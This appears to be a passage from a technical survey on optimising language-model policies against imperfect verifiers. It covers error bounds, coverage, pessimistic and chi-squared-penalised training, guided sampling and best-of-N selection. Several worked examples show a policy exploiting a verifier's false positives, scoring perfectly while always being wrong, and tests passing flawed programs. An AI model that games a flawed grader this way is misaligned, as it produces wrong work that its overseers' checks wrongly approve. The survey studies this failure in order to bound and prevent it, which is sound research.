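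This verifier has 1,024 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the formula for clean labels gives about 325,000 examples to guarantee at most 7% error, roughly 400 times as many as Botta and colleagues used. If $d$ is instead the number of features, $d/\varepsilon$ is about 7,300, still nine times the number they used. The task was also favourable, because the verifier used representations from the model that had made the errors, and those representations apparently already separated most bad strings from good ones.

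Botta and colleagues repeated the method with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, on the task of writing test cases for a simple function. A linear verifier recognised errors in unfinished outputs with 96% accuracy, and deeper verifiers reached 97%. When the researchers used the verifiers to choose where CodeLlama should back up and try again, the linear one led to distinct, correct test cases 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% to 69.9% for the deeper ones. These differences are within the experiment's margin of error, so the extra percentage point of verifier accuracy brought no measurable improvement.

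## How verifier error becomes loss of policy quality

With CodeLlama, a slightly more accurate verifier did not lead to better test cases. Optimising against a verifier that is right about nearly all of the base policy's responses can even produce a policy that is always wrong. The loss of quality depends on which responses the verifier misjudges and how often the new policy produces them.

### Errors on two policies' responses

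Let $r(x,y)$ be the oracle's judgement of a response and $\hat r(x,y)$ the verifier's score, and let $R(\pi)$ and $\hat R(\pi)$ be the oracle reward and the verifier reward of a policy $\pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that training could reach and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest verifier reward. The shortfall of $\hat\pi$ splits into three parts:

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) = \left[R(\pi^*) - \hat R(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat R(\pi^*) - \hat R(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat R(\hat\pi) - R(\hat\pi)\right].$$

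The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest verifier reward. Each of the others is at most the verifier's average error on that policy's responses, so

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|r - \hat r| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|r - \hat r|.$$

If training stops before it reaches the highest verifier reward, the amount it missed has to be added to the right-hand side.

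When the verifier simply accepts or rejects each response, the only errors that can reduce policy quality are false negatives on the best policy's responses and false positives on the learned policy's. Suppose the best policy is correct 90% of the time and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of its responses. The best policy's verifier reward is then at least 0.85, and so is the learned policy's. If 20% of the learned policy's responses are false positives, its oracle reward could be as low as 0.65.

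The training data do not directly limit either error, since the labelled responses come from the base policy.

### Carrying the error over to another policy

An error that the base policy rarely triggers matters more if another policy triggers it often. Write $\Delta$ for the absolute error $|r - \hat r|$. Its average under any policy $\pi$ is a reweighted average under the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,\Delta\right] \le C_{\max}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta],$$

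where $C_{\max}(\pi)$ is the largest value of the ratio. If no response is more than ten times as probable under the new policy, the average error grows at most tenfold. If the new policy gives responses that the base policy never gives, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

Suppose that 0.1% of the base policy's responses use an odd format and are all wrong, and that the verifier accepts them all but judges every other response correctly. Its average error on the base policy's responses is 0.1%. Now take a policy that produces only the odd-format responses, with the same relative probabilities as in the base policy. Its verifier reward is 1 and its oracle reward is 0. Each of its responses is 1,000 times as probable as before, so the bound allows an error of 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which equals the actual error. The KL divergence from the base policy is $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats,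 or about 0.0015 nats per token for a 4,500-token response.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this problem, because a test set of 1,000 base-policy responses has a 37% chance of containing none in the bad format. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% for every policy with a ratio of up to 1,000 requires an error of at most 0.005% on base-policy responses. With $2^{1000}$ candidates and 99% confidence, the formula for clean labels gives about 14 million labels for that error, compared with 70,000 for an error of 1%.

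A policy can maximise the verifier reward without using the bad format, because always answering correctly also scores 1. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps accepted responses in the same proportions as the base policy. The same verifier error therefore does much more damage on problems that the base policy rarely solves. If the base policy solves a problem 40% of the time, the bad format makes up only 0.25% of the accepted responses, but if it solves a problem 0.01% of the time, the bad format makes up 91%.

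### Average ratios and squared error

The largest ratio can be very high because of a few responses that hardly affect the policy's quality. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that uses an average ratio instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2].$$

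*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses $C(\pi)$ to measure *coverage*, with smaller values meaning better coverage. $C(\pi) - 1$ is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. The error now enters as a squared error, which training with squared loss is meant to reduce.

Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to responses that are 10,000 times as common as before, and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Its largest ratio is 10,000, but its average ratio is only about 101. If the verifier gives wrong verdicts on 0.01% of base-policy responses, the first bound allows an error rate of 100% and the second allows 10%. The true error rate cannot be much above 1%, so the second bound is still loose. The first bound is tighter for a policy close to the base policy. With a ratio of 2 throughout and the same verifier, it gives 0.02%, while the second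 bound, which takes a square root, gives 1.4%.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a huge ratio on a few responses adds little to it. A policy within 6.9 nats of the base policy can make an error in 5% of its responses that the base policy makes less than once in $10^{61}$ responses. A policy with an average ratio of at most 1,000 can make an error that often only if the base policy makes it at least once in 400,000 responses.

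### Pessimism

The verifier's error is harder to control on the learned policy's responses than on the best policy's. The best policy does not depend on the verifier, so there is no reason to expect it to favour responses that the verifier misjudges. Training selects the learned policy for its high verifier scores, and this favours responses that the verifier overrates. A guarantee that covers both terms needs small ratios for every policy that training might select. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that methods such as DPO, when used to train a policy, cannot avoid this requirement.

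*Pessimism* removes the second term. Instead of a single verifier, the developer keeps the set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ of all candidates that fit the labels well, and chooses the policy whose reward is highest under its least favourable verifier in the set. If the true rule $r$ is in the set, then for any comparison policy $\pi_c$ that training could have chosen,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(\pi_c) - R(\hat\pi) &\le R(\pi_c) - \min_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \hat R(\hat\pi) \\
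&\le R(\pi_c) - \min_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \hat R(\pi_c) \\
&\le \max_{\hat r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}|r - \hat r|.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the minimum is taken over a set of rules that includes the true one, so the minimum cannot exceed the learned policy's oracle reward. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case reward. The final bound involves only the comparison policy's responses.

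In the format example, suppose the labelled data contain no response in the bad format. A candidate verifier that accepts the format and one that rejects it then fit the data equally well. The policy that always uses the format scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so its worst-case reward is 0. A policy that gives correct answers in the usual format scores 1 under both, so pessimistic optimisation selects it. It would select the same policy even if responses in the other format were correct, so it can miss good responses that the data do not cover.

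### A penalty that has the same effect

Finding the least favourable verifier among all the networks that fit the data is not feasible at the scale of a language model. A penalty on the average ratio gives a similar guarantee with only one verifier. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and because $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$,

$$R(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat R(\pi) - \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2} \;\ge\; \hat R(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

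The last term is the same for every policy. Maximising $\hat R(\pi) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)$ therefore maximises a lower bound on the oracle reward. Comparing the bound at the chosen policy with its value at $\pi^*$, and setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$, gives

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \le 2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only the base policy and one such verifier can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For any average ratio from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case where the shortfall is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With an average ratio of 100 and a squared error of 0.0001, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, and in the worst case a shortfall of at least 0.025 is unavoidable. The guarantee also requires a suitable $\beta$, which depends on two quantities that a developer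 may not know.

The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's base probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.04$, it cannot exceed 26.

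Suppose the base policy never solves a problem, and the only accepted responses are the 0.1% in the bad format. The chi-squared penalty raises their share to 2.6%, while a KL penalty with the same coefficient raises it to nearly 100%. The chi-squared penalty limits correct responses equally, so a correct solution that the base policy finds 0.1% of the time would also stop at 2.6%. A KL coefficient of about 0.3 would impose the same limit on this problem. But on a problem that the base policy solves 40% of the time, that KL coefficient would leave about 5% of the optimal policy's responses rejected, while the chi-squared penalty would leave none. Huang and colleagues point to a more general result, that in some cases no KL coefficient achieves the guarantee.

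### The theorem of Setlur and colleagues

Setlur and colleagues apply the pessimism argument to verifiers trained with squared loss. Their accuracy theorem bounds the average error on responses from the base policy to order $H\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$. As before, $H$ is the response length and $n$ is the number of labelled responses. The reward is the number of tokens left once a response has reached the right answer, so the shortfall is also measured in tokens.

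If the true rule is one of the candidates, it survives training with high probability. If it does survive, and the policy is the one with the best worst-case reward over the surviving verifiers, then the chain of inequalities above limits the policy's shortfall. Against any comparison policy, the shortfall is at most the largest error that a surviving verifier makes on the comparison policy's responses.

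It remains to find a comparison policy that is both good and well covered. Setlur and colleagues want to compete with the best policy within a given chi-squared divergence of the base policy. On a problem where this best policy has divergence $\kappa_x$ from the base policy, a version of the Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that its average reward is at most

$$m_x + \sigma_x\sqrt{\kappa_x},$$

where $m_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the base policy's reward on that problem. They then assume that on every problem the base policy reaches this level with probability at least $c_0$, a condition they call *anti-concentration*.

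The comparison policy samples from the base policy but keeps only responses that reach the level. Its average reward is at least that of the best policy, and no response becomes more than $1/c_0$ times as probable. The largest-ratio bound then gives

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{c_0}\cdot\frac{H\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor in $\delta$.

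When every correct response earns the same reward $H$, $c_0$ is the base policy's success rate on the hardest problem. If the base policy solves that problem 20% of the time, its reward has mean $0.2H$ and standard deviation $0.4H$. A policy that always solves the problem has a chi-squared divergence of 4 from the base policy, so the required level is $0.2H + 0.4H \times 2 = H$. The base policy reaches this level whenever it is correct, which is 20% of the time.

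In the earlier example with 70,000 labels and responses of 4,500 tokens, the verifier's average error was at most about 45 tokens, ignoring constants. If $c_0$ is 0.2, the policy's shortfall is at most about 225 tokens, or 5% of the maximum reward. If $c_0$ is 0.01, the bound is 4,500 tokens, which guarantees nothing because it equals the maximum reward.

### Comparison with imitation

Setlur and colleagues use this theorem to compare verifiers with imitation, where a model learns from $n$ correct expert responses with no information about rewards. Suppose the expert sometimes solves a problem quickly and sometimes slowly. The model can estimate the share of quick solutions only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and without reward information it can't learn to prefer them. If quick and slow solutions differ in reward by about $H$ tokens, the loss is of order $H/\sqrt n$.

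Their lower bound makes this precise. They construct a family $\Pi'$ of experts so similar that $n$ examples cannot reliably tell them apart, and show that in the worst case every imitation method falls short by at least the order of

$$\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi'|}{n}},$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the expert's reward on the median problem. When $\tilde\sigma$ is proportional to $H$, this is the $H/\sqrt n$ rate. When the expert's solutions all earn nearly the same reward, the lower bound is small and imitation may work well.

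The verifier's rate of $H/n$ is better for large $n$, but the factor $1/c_0$ can increase the number of examples needed before its bound is smaller than the imitation bound. If $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ and $\log|\Pi'|$ are both 693 and $\tilde\sigma$ is about $H$, then with 70,000 examples the imitation bound is about 10% of $H$. The verifier bound is 5% of $H$ if $c_0$ is 0.2, but 20% if $c_0$ is 0.05. The two bounds are equal at $n = 693/c_0^2$, which is about 17,000 examples for $c_0 = 0.2$ and 277,000 for $c_0 = 0.05$. These figures ignore constants and compare a guarantee for the verifier with the worst case for imitation.

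Setlur and colleagues' main result from the two bounds is a gap that grows as $\sqrt H$ when the number of examples grows in proportion to $H$. For $H = 4{,}500$, $\sqrt H$ is 67 tokens, only 1.5% of the budget, and this share falls as the budget grows. They argue that the gap still matters because, at large budgets, the best expert can improve only by solving more problems.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

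Pessimism protects against uncertainty that remains after training, but only if the true rule is among the surviving candidates. Consistently wrong labels can eliminate that rule. If an automatic checker accepts the bad format, 10,000 labelled responses will include about ten in that format, all wrongly labelled correct. Training may then discard every candidate that rejects the format. If it does, a policy that always uses the format would have a worst-case verifier reward of 1 and an oracle reward of 0.

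Developers can approximate pessimism by training several verifiers and using the lowest score. Setlur and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. But verifiers trained on the same labels can make the same mistake, in which case even the lowest score may be too high.

Setlur and colleagues measured coverage on MATH with $\kappa$ set to 0.5. About a quarter of a base model's correct responses reached the required level, on both easier and harder problems, so $c_0$ is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. This multiplies the error by about 13 at 30% accuracy and by 400 at 1%. These figures are averages over groups of problems, but the theorem requires the condition to hold on every problem. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, $c_0$ is at most 0.0001, and the theorem excludes problems the policy never solves.

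Coverage can be extremely poor without good pretraining. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is correct, their bound on the difficulty of learning grows as $S^L$. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, it grows as $S \times L$. With ten steps and ten options for each, $S^L$ is ten billion and $S \times L$ is 100. A base policy that guessed every step at random would have a $c_0$ of one in ten billion, so a verifier for whole responses would be of little use.

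### Experiments with a hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues tested their predictions on an artificial task. Each problem is a list of five numbers from 1 to 10, and a response is correct if it contains, consecutively and in order, the results of doubling each number and adding 5. For 3, 1, 7, 2, 6, the required sequence is 11, 7, 19, 9, 17. The model is not given the rule, and a correct response receives a higher reward the earlier it completes the sequence.

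The base policy was GPT2-xl, fine-tuned on responses from a mixture of hand-written procedures, some much more reliable than others. The verifier was another GPT2-xl, trained to classify responses by their reward. Reinforcement learning then used the verifier's output as the reward, with a KL penalty. Unlike the procedure in the theorem, this one doesn't use squared loss or pessimism.

For imitation, the researchers sampled from the base policy until they found a correct response to each problem, then fine-tuned on those responses. The fine-tuning uses no rewards, but finding the responses requires checking whether they are correct, so in practice this form of imitation also depends on labels.

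With a data budget of 1,024, imitation fell further behind the expert as the token budget grew. The policy trained by reinforcement learning against the verifier nearly matched the expert up to a much larger token budget, then began to fall behind. With the token budget fixed at 64, both methods improved with more data, but reinforcement learning improved faster. When both budgets grew together, the gap between the methods widened, as the theory predicts.

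The verifier's accuracy rose at first with response length, because longer samples from the base policy contained more successes. It fell as responses grew longer still, probably because the verifier had to choose among more classes. Setlur and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, and at every length these did better than policies trained against the verifier. Setlur and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the verifier's errors.

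Imitation did better when the base policy's responses were very similar to each other. The verifier was then accurate on those responses but did poorly on those of the policy trained against it. This is an effect of the second term of the basic inequality, because a narrower base policy made the training responses easier to verify but left the verifier less able to judge different ones.

### Experiments on mathematics problems

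Setlur and colleagues also compared the two approaches on MATH, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a verifier the same size as the policy on 0/1 labels with cross-entropy, so this experiment also differs from the theorem. They used the verifier to pick the best of $N$ responses. They did not run reinforcement learning here because the long responses would have required too much compute.

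The imitation method taught the model to revise its own solutions. Each training example joined several incorrect solutions to a correct one, and at test time the model kept revising until it used up its token budget. A majority vote over the revisions decided the final answer.

With 16,384 training examples, best-of-N used test-time tokens 8 times as efficiently as imitation. With a budget of 4,096 tokens per problem, it used training data 6 times as efficiently. These figures probably overstate the saving in total computation, because the token budget includes the generated text but not the computation the verifier needs to read it. The larger verifier was more accurate than the smaller one at every amount of training data.

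Best-of-N also did better on both MATH and AIME problems than s1, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of one of Google's Gemini models. Both methods had the same number of tokens, which best-of-N used for many short responses and s1 used for one long line of reasoning.

Setlur and colleagues grouped the MATH problems by how much the base model's rewards varied and gave both methods 1,024 tokens. Imitation did better on problems with low variation. Best-of-N did better on those with high variation, and because these were the majority, it also did better overall. The researchers suggest that poor coverage or an inaccurate verifier explains why best-of-N did worse on the low-variation problems.

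These experiments support the claim that verifiers can make better use of varied responses than imitation can. They do not test the bound, because none of them used the pessimistic procedure that the theorem covers.

### Verifiers that guide each step

A verifier can also guide a response while the model is writing it. At each step, the sampler multiplies the base policy's probability for each next token by the verifier's score for the response with that token added, then rescales the products to sum to one. If every score is the exact probability that the base policy would finish the response correctly, this method produces only correct responses, in the same relative proportions as under the base policy.

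*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains why using a verifier to guide generation at each step can be far more efficient than judging complete responses. A policy that at most doubles the probability of each token can make a response of $H$ tokens $2^H$ times as probable. Finding such a response by sampling complete ones could take a number of attempts exponential in $H$, while guidance at each step only has to correct small differences. But small errors in the verifier's scores can accumulate across steps.

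In one example, the base policy writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler should choose *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the verifier's score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*. The sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters will contain about 5,240 *a*s instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many. All the strings are still correct, but their distribution barely overlaps with the intended one.

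Errors can also remove the guidance altogether. In another example, the target policy picks the digit 1 over 0 in 73% of cases. The verifier's score is always one step late, so it doesn't depend on the digit the sampler is about to choose. Every score is within a factor of two of the right value, but the sampler picks 1 only half the time, as the base policy does.

Such failures can occur even when a verifier's average error is small, if correct responses are rare. Suppose a response has 40 steps with two options each, only one of the $2^{40}$ possible responses is correct, and the base policy chooses at random. Even after 20 correct steps, the chance of finishing correctly is only about one in a million. A verifier that scores every partial response of up to 20 steps as 0, and longer ones exactly, is never wrong by more than about one in a million. But it gives no help with the first 20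 steps, so finding the correct response takes on the order of a million attempts.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that low average squared error is not enough, even with unlimited attempts, if the sampler cannot check finished responses with an oracle. In a version of their construction with ten binary digits, the base policy starts with 1 in all but one of every 10,000 responses and chooses the other nine digits at random. The target policy starts with 0 half the time, and after a 0 it almost always follows a secret sequence of nine digits. The verifier gives every continuation after an initial 0 the correct score for the secret sequence.

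At any length, these scores are wrong on at most 0.01% of the base policy's responses and less than 0.05% of the target policy's. But the scores are the same whatever the secret sequence is, so they contain no information about it. No method can do better than guess among 512 possibilities, while the target policy produces the right one about half the time. The failure is mainly in coverage, since the secret response has a reward of only 0.58, compared with 0.50 for any response that starts with 1.

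This does not contradict the chi-squared bound for complete responses, which guarantees nothing here because the target policy's average ratio is about 1.3 million. The individual token ratios are much smaller, at most 5,000 for the first digit and about 2 for each later one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when these smaller ratios are under control, low squared error is not enough to guarantee that guidance at each step works, because a rare first step can lead the target policy into a region where the verifier has hardly been tested.

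Their remedy is a sampler called VGB, which can delete the latest token as well as add a new one. The probability of deleting depends on the verifier's score for the current text, so a low score after a bad step can still lead to a correction. If every score is within a constant factor of the true value and the sampler can check complete responses exactly, VGB gets as close to the target distribution as desired. The number of moves, including restarts, grows roughly as the cube of the response length. Under a weaker condition that limits the average relative error on the target policy's responses, VGB still gives most of those responses a reasonable probability.

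In the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than ordinary guided sampling when both used a trained verifier, and its advantage grew with length. For generated Python test cases, the error in the length distribution was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) with VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) with ordinary guided sampling. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% with VGB and 37.0% with ordinary guided sampling.

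## Choosing the best of many samples with an imperfect verifier

The simplest way to optimise a policy against a verifier is to sample several complete responses and keep the one the verifier scores highest. This leaves the base policy's parameters fixed, so we can calculate exactly how the verifier's errors affect the result.

### The ceiling for yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses to a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 90 correct and 45 incorrect. A developer who samples until the verifier accepts a response will return a correct one 66.7% of the time. Allowing more samples cannot raise this figure, because every accepted response has the same one-in-three chance of being wrong.

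A small budget can lower it, since the verifier may reject everything. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a correct response within $N$ samples as

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),$$

where $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a response (here 0.135) and $a$ is the chance that it accepts the response and the response is correct (0.09). Ten samples give 51% and fifty give 66.6%. The chance that at least one of fifty samples is correct is 99.5%, so by then nearly all the failures are the verifier's.

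The ceiling is easiest to calculate as odds. If $p$ is the share of correct responses, the odds that an accepted response is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{share of correct responses accepted}}{\text{share of incorrect responses accepted}}.$$

In the example this is 1/9 × 18, or 2 to 1. If the verifier accepted every correct response, the ceiling would rise only to 69%. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of correct responses and 0.5% of incorrect ones has a ceiling of 91%, although its Youden's index is lower (0.445 against the first verifier's 0.85). It accepts about one sample in 20 on average, compared with one in 7.4 for the first verifier.

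The ceiling also depends on how often the policy solves the problem. With the original error rates, the ceiling is 15% for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time. Many problems are this hard for real policies. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once, but the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

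Running the verifier again on the same response can raise the ceiling or lower it. If each run independently has a 5% chance of accepting an incorrect response, a majority of three verdicts accepts only 0.7% of incorrect responses, and the ceiling rises to 94%. But suppose the 5% comes entirely from 6% of incorrect responses, each of which the verifier accepts five times out of six. A majority of many verdicts then accepts all of that 6%, and the ceiling falls to 65% even if the majority also accepts every correct response. Iyengar proves that extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they multiply false acceptances by more than they multiply true ones. Language models used as judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

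### Can a weak model catch up by resampling?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) tested this on two programming benchmarks, with the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the oracle. The researchers used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ to estimate each model's accuracy if it could resample without limit until a program passed the original tests. For many of the weaker models, this estimate was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

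One false positive was a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted them to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no fractions. Some other false positives may have been correct programs, since extended tests sometimes reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks in which a fault in the extended tests failed every program.

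They also worked out a simple model of resampling, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones. Unlimited resampling raises accuracy from 56% to 72%, which is still below that of a stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

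Later attempts are also riskier than early ones, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. After one rejection, that probability rises from 42% to 83%. The second attempt produces a correct program that the verifier accepts 26% of the time, and a wrong one that it accepts 19% of the time. For the third attempt, the figures are 15% and 21%. If returning a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. In the experiments themselves, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested.

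Weak models produce more false positives in the sense that a larger share of their *accepted* programs are wrong. The false positive rate defined earlier is the share of *incorrect* programs that the tests accept, and it can be higher for stronger models. Iyengar found that it rises with the model's ability on three programming benchmarks. Both can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are harder to detect. For example, if a model is correct 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct responses and 20% of its incorrect ones, only 5% of the accepted responses are wrong. In the opening example, the false positive rate was a quarter as high, but a third of the accepted responses were wrong.

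### Graded scores and the ROC curve

When a verifier gives graded scores, the developer can choose the threshold for acceptance. At each threshold, the verifier accepts a share $F$ of incorrect responses and a share $T(F)$ of correct ones. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots $T(F)$ against $F$. Raising the threshold moves the verifier along the curve towards the origin, where it accepts almost nothing.

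By the odds formula, accuracy depends on the ratio $T(F)/F$. As the threshold rises, this ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, $T'(0)$. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that resampling with an ever higher threshold and best-of-N with an ever larger $N$ approach the same accuracy,

$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + 1 - p}.$$

This holds when the curve starts at the origin. If some correct responses score higher than every incorrect one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100%.

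Three invented verifiers show how much the slope matters. They all accept the same responses as the verifier in the opening example, 90% of correct and 5% of incorrect ones, and give the rest a low score. The first gives every response it accepts the same score. The second gives a higher score to 30% of all correct responses and 0.1% of all incorrect ones. The third gives this higher score to 1% of each. Their slopes at the origin are 18, 300 and 1. If 10% of the policy's responses are correct, best-of-N has the following accuracy.

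| Verifier | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all accepted responses | 18% | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| Top score mostly for correct responses | 18% | 55% | 95% | 97% |
| Top score mostly for incorrect responses | 18% | 49% | 32% | 10% |

With two samples the verifiers are almost indistinguishable, because few pairs contain a response with the top score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If best-of-$N$ accuracy has a limit below 100%, then for any chosen $N$ some other verifier gives nearly the same accuracy up to that point but approaches 100% afterwards, and another does the same but approaches zero. Labelling responses to measure the slope directly is also expensive. The second verifier gives its top score to one incorrect response in 1,000, so a developer would need several thousand labelled incorrect responses to estimate that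 rate well.

Accuracy can fall as $N$ grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, which means that some higher scores indicate a lower chance of being correct. The third verifier has such a curve. An incorrect response with an unusually high score has little effect on accuracy when $N$ is small, but when $N$ is large, such a response is selected most of the time.

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models, which they prompted to rate responses from 0 to 10 after reasoning about them. For each of a few questions, they scored 1,000 responses, estimated the ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close, though this was a fairly easy test because they used the same responses to estimate the curve and measure the accuracy. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N gave nearly the same accuracy with different verifiers up to $N = 3$, then the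 results diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter verifier did equally well with few samples and differed only with more.

For the same average number of samples, resampling up to a threshold was more accurate than best-of-N, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this holds for any concave curve. With the first verifier in the table, resampling reaches 66.7% accuracy with an average of 7.4 samples, while best-of-8 reaches only 46%. Resampling stops early when a good response appears and continues when none has. However, the number of samples needed for any one problem is unpredictable, and the samples are hard to draw in parallel.

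### The decline after 400 samples

Cobbe and colleagues had already observed a decline in 2021, when best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K with their 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to 400 samples and then fell. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that average accuracy could not have fallen if the ROC curve had been concave on every problem. On some problems, then, the verifier must have given its highest scores to responses that were less likely to be correct than those ranked just below.

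Cobbe and colleagues improved accuracy further by taking a vote among the final answers of several top-ranked responses. The best number of responses to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples. Voting helps because a few overrated responses can no longer decide the result alone. With the third verifier in the table, 1,000 samples contain about ten responses with the top score, only one of them correct. The next 20 include about 14 correct ones. The correct answer therefore gets about 15 votes among the top 30 responses and wins unless nearly all the incorrect responses give the same wrong answer. The method requires answers that a program can compare, so it does not work directly for proofs.

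### A bound from squared error

A developer who doesn't know the verifier's ROC curve may still know its squared error. Huang and colleagues, whose work on coverage and the chi-squared penalty appeared in the previous section, use this error to bound the shortfall of best-of-N.

Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the $N$ samples, so no response becomes more than $N$ times as probable as under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the verifier's average error on the returned responses is then at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is its mean squared error on the base policy's responses. A small $N$ has a different cost, since the samples may contain nothing as good as the responses of the comparison policy $\pi^*$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once $N$ is large enough for the result to apply, the shortfall is at most of order

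$$\frac{C(\pi^*)\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the average ratio $C(\pi^*)$ is 10, the squared error is 0.0001 and constants are ignored, the bound is 0.56 at $N = 100$ and reaches its minimum of about 0.31 near $N = 440$. At $N = 10{,}000$ it exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the verifier overrates a fraction $1/N$ of responses and is otherwise accurate. A sample of size $N$ will often contain an overrated response, and best-of-N will then return it. The verifier can overrate these responses by as much as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ without its mean squared error exceeding $\varepsilon^2$. Huang and colleagues prove that for every $N$ there are cases where best-of-N loses about this much, up to logarithmic factors, even with good coverage. In the worst case, best-of-N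 with the best choice of $N$ still has a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method has a shortfall of order $\varepsilon$.

Correctness is a more favourable case. If the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time, another policy can always solve it without making any response more than ten times as probable as the base policy does. The first term of the bound then shrinks to $e^{-N/10}$, so about 50 samples bring the bound down to 0.08. Best-of-N is nearly optimal here only if the developer stops at roughly the right number of samples.

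Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty to the samples without training. It first uses the scores of $N$ responses to estimate $\lambda$, the constant in the formula for the penalty's optimal policy. It then goes through the responses in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to the formula's multiplier, and outputs the first one accepted.

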